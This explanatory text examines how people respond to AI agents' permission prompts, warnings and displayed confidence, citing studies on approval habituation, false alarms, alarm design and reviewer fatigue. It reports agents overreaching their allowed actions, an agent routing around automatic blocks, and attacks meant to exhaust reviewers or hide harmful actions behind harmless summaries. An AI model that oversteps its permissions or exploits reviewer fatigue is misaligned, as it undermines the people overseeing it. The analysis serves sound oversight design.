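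## How people respond to prompts, warnings and displayed confidence

When the email assistant's user answered wrongly 5% of the time, asking a one-minute question was still the best choice at a probability of 75%. But the 5% was invented, and it stayed the same however many questions the assistant asked. In experiments, people who see a series of similar requests often approve the one they should refuse.

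### Approval by habit

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Many ask for permission before running a command that could do harm. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

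Careful users can have a high approval rate. If 97 commands in 100 are safe, someone who reads every request will approve 97% of them. How people respond to a request they should refuse is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

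An approval from these testers was almost no evidence that a command was safe. Even if they approved every safe command, an approval would be only 1/0.864, or about 1.16, times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one. If a command has a 10% chance of being dangerous, such an approval lowers that chance to about 9%.

People may take more care with their own files than the testers did in a test environment. Anthropic also used the result to promote a product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. A separate experiment found people more careful, but not careful enough to rely on. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, in which some actions went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Those who had to decide on each action approved 40% of the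 overreaching ones they saw. Another group first wrote standing rules, most of which told the agent to ask (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). This group approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules sent back to them. The 67% leaves out everything the rules had already settled, so it doesn't prove that writing rules made people less careful.

In a survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, about a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. Developers who review their agents' code carefully can still approve the agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind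 of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report being more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show causation, but it gives little reason to expect that telling users about risks will make them review actions more closely.

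Other users turn the questions off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains, so users can't judge it properly without opening the script.

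It is less clear how people's responses change over months of real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. Reviewers who correctly noticed that the code had improved would also approve more of it and comment less.

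### Warnings that people stop noticing

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, starts quickly. In the brain-scanning study *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked how people responded to app permission warnings over three weeks. Each weekday, participants downloaded and evaluated three phone apps, and a warning listed the permissions each app requested. About a third of the warnings included a risky permission. The analysis covered 102 people, who saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings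 kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. A day without warnings partly restored people's attention.

Repetition may not be the whole explanation, because nothing bad happened to participants who installed a risky app, and they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues think habituation was a key factor, because the changing warnings stayed more effective even though ignoring them was just as harmless. A designer can use a new colour or a moving border to make people look again, but neither gives them a reason to believe a warning that is usually wrong.

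### When most alarms are false

A warning system can detect most dangers even when most of its alerts are false alarms. Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and that the system flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 commands, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 15% of its alerts (90 of 585) are correct, so a user who dismisses every alert without reading it will be right about 85% of the time.

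The system could instead alert the user only when the calibrated posterior probability of danger is above 90%. On average, at least 90% of its alerts will then be right. But the prior odds of danger are 1 to 99, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least 891 to bring them to 9 to 1. Many dangerous commands won't look that suspicious. Suppose 40 of the 100 dangerous commands do, along with 4 harmless ones.

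| Rule | Alerts | Alerts that are right | Dangerous commands not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 90% of dangerous and 5% of harmless commands | 585 | 15% | 10 |
| Flag above a 90% posterior | 44 | 91% | 60 |

With a perfectly attentive user, the first rule stops 90 dangerous commands and the second stops 40. If the designer knows how bad a missed danger and a false alert each are, they can calculate which rule is better, and the first wins when a missed danger is much worse. That calculation assumes that people respond equally well to both rules. If they respond correctly to 95% of the true alerts under the second rule, it stops 38 dangerous commands. The first rule then stops more only if people respond correctly to over 42% of its true alerts, which are mixed with 495 false ones.

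False alarms do less harm when they don't go to a person. In Anthropic's internal tests, its automatic check on an AI agent's actions blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. At these rates, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 actions will produce about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones, so only about a sixth of the blocks are right. But the agent usually responds to a block by looking for another way to do the task. The check stops the agent and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

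### False alarms and misses

A false alarm also affects how people respond to later alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students use a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the other three had an alarm.

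| Alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s |

The two imperfect alarms made the same number of mistakes, but the one prone to false alarms hurt performance more. Students who had it took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no alarm, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings. They also followed the target less well while the alarm was silent. Because this alarm never missed a failure, they could safely ignore the gauge during silence, but they apparently kept checking it. The alarm prone to misses also made students watch the gauge more, but when it did sound, they responded as fast as students with the perfect alarm.

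Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms stand out more than misses and so reduce trust in the whole system. Rice and McCarley reported the same pattern in 2011. Each group in the first experiment had only eight students, and failures were far more common than in most real systems. Even so, 56% of the alarms in the false-alarm group were right, well above the 15% in the earlier example.

In the threshold formula, W/(W + M), W counts only the immediate harm of a wrong action. If each false alarm also makes people slower to respond to the next true one, W should include that harm too, and the threshold for sounding an alarm should be higher.

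### Alarms with more than one level

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a way around this choice in 1988. Their likelihood alarm has several levels, which indicate how probable a problem is. In the example with 10,000 commands, an ordinary alarm would give the same warning for all 585 flagged commands. A likelihood alarm could show the 44 most suspicious ones as "probably dangerous" and the other 541 as "possibly dangerous". In the first group, 40 commands (91%) are dangerous, compared with 50 (9%) in the second. A user can deal with the 44 immediately and look through the others when there is time.

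*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) found that people with a likelihood alarm responded to fewer alarms but were better at telling true ones from false ones, especially when they were busy. However, responding less often can also mean missing real dangers. If users of the two-level system never look at "possibly dangerous" commands, they will miss 50 of the 90 dangers it detected.

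### Showing people the probability

A program can go further and show the probability itself. In the email example this would achieve little, because users know better than the assistant whether they want an appointment. It is more promising when the person and the program judge the same fact, such as whether an invoice is genuine.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 people, who judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions, then chose between their own answer and a model's, and earned a small bonus for being right. Some also saw how often the model was right in similar cases, such as eight times out of ten. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

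People who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, whereas people who couldn't see it trusted the model about equally in every case. But showing the confidence didn't make people's final answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time by themselves and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of confidence. People mostly agreed already with its high-confidence answers, and the cases where its confidence was low were usually hard for them too, so falling back on their own judgement didn't help.

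That study used an old model, but the explanation doesn't depend on how good the model is. People can use a displayed probability to decide when to distrust the model, but this improves the result only if they have a better alternative. More recent work shows that people may also ignore good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy, but only to 49.8%. Adding explanations made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%). The more confident people were before they saw the AI's answer, the less likely they were to change their minds when it differed from their own.

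People can also rely too much on software. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognized cause of bad outcomes. An average "trust" score can hide both errors, so tests need separate counts of how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

### Experts who know something the model does not

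Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of an infection, and 30 of them have it. A doctor who knows nothing else about these patients can't do better than to use 30% as the probability for each. But the doctor also sees the patients, whose appearance isn't an input to the model. Suppose 40 of them look very ill, and 24 of those 40 are infected, compared with 6 of the other 60.

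| | Patients | Infected | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look very ill | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Do not look very ill | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All with a stated 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The 30% estimate is accurate for the whole group but wrong for every patient the doctor sees. If the treatment threshold is 40%, a doctor who follows the model treats nobody, even though 40 patients should be treated.

Jessica Hullman argues on a statistics blog that calibration is enough for good decisions only when the decision-maker has no information beyond the prediction. Hospitals often keep a doctor in charge because they expect the doctor to have information the model lacks. If they wanted doctors to follow the prediction blindly, they could automate the decision.

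The doctor also cannot easily correct the number by intuition. Among these 100 patients, looking very ill is 3.5 times as common in the infected as in the others, and multiplying the odds of 3 to 7 by 3.5 gives the correct probability, 60%. But suppose the ratio among patients in general is 10, partly because of fever, which the model has already taken into account. A doctor who uses the general ratio counts the fever twice and arrives at 81%. The email assistant made the same mistake when it counted a quoted message as new evidence.

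Testing the model's calibration doesn't show the right ratio, because the test data lack the doctor's observation. Somebody has to record how patients looked, along with the model's probability and the outcome. The hospital can then give the observation to the model as an input, or tell doctors how much to adjust the probability. Zhang and colleagues also tested a condition in which people knew that the model lacked one fact, the person's marital status. Knowing this made no significant difference, but including marital status raised the model's accuracy only from 83% to 84%, so people had little to gain from it.

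### What a question costs when people stop reading

In the earlier calculation with a fallible user, wrong answers were equally likely in both directions. Habit produces only one kind of error, an automatic "yes". Let h be the share of questions that users approve without reading, and suppose that they answer the others correctly and that every question still interrupts them for a minute. With a wrong invitation at ten minutes and a missed one at four, the expected cost of asking is

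1 + h × 10 × (1 − p)

Comparing this with the costs of acting and doing nothing gives the ask range for each h.

| Questions approved without reading | Do nothing below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 90% |
| 25% | 54% | 87% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 65% or more | 71% | 71% |

If users approve 65% of the dangerous commands they are asked about, the range of probabilities in which the assistant should ask disappears. Anthropic's testers approved 86%, so if users were as inattentive as they were, the assistant should never ask.

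The assistant has some influence over h. If it asks only when the probability is between 25% and 90%, the right answer to many of its questions is "no". In the reliability table for 1,000 messages, it asked 200 questions, and users wanted the appointment in 99 of those cases. People who have to refuse about half the time have a reason to read the questions. Claude Code's users refuse 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

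Users are more likely to approve out of habit when a program always asks before a serious action, because nearly all such actions are right. In the earlier example, a question that cost the user €0.50 was worthwhile before a €500 purchase if the program was less than 99.9% sure. If users approve 86% of wrong purchases without noticing, the question prevents only 14% of the losses and is worthwhile only if the program is less than about 99.3% sure. Always asking works best where serious actions are rare enough for the question to stand out. Where they are common, it is safer to limit what the program can do or make its actions easy to undo.

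More human review can make a system less reliable. Suppose an agent runs 500 commands a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the 50 with the highest probability of danger include 8 of the 10. A reviewer who sees only those 50 catches 90% of the 8, or about 7, while one who has to approve all 500 gets tired and catches 30% of the 10, or 3. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, and found that sending the reviewer every action let more danger through than sending a selection. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so a company can't use it to determine how many requests its own staff can handle.

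Attackers can exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. It also reports Microsoft's view that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person.

A team can measure h as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing users a request that they should refuse but that does nothing if they approve it. With 100 such tests early in users' sessions and 100 later, a fall in refusals from 17% to 5% would usually be clear. The tests should be rare, since each one gives users another prompt to read.
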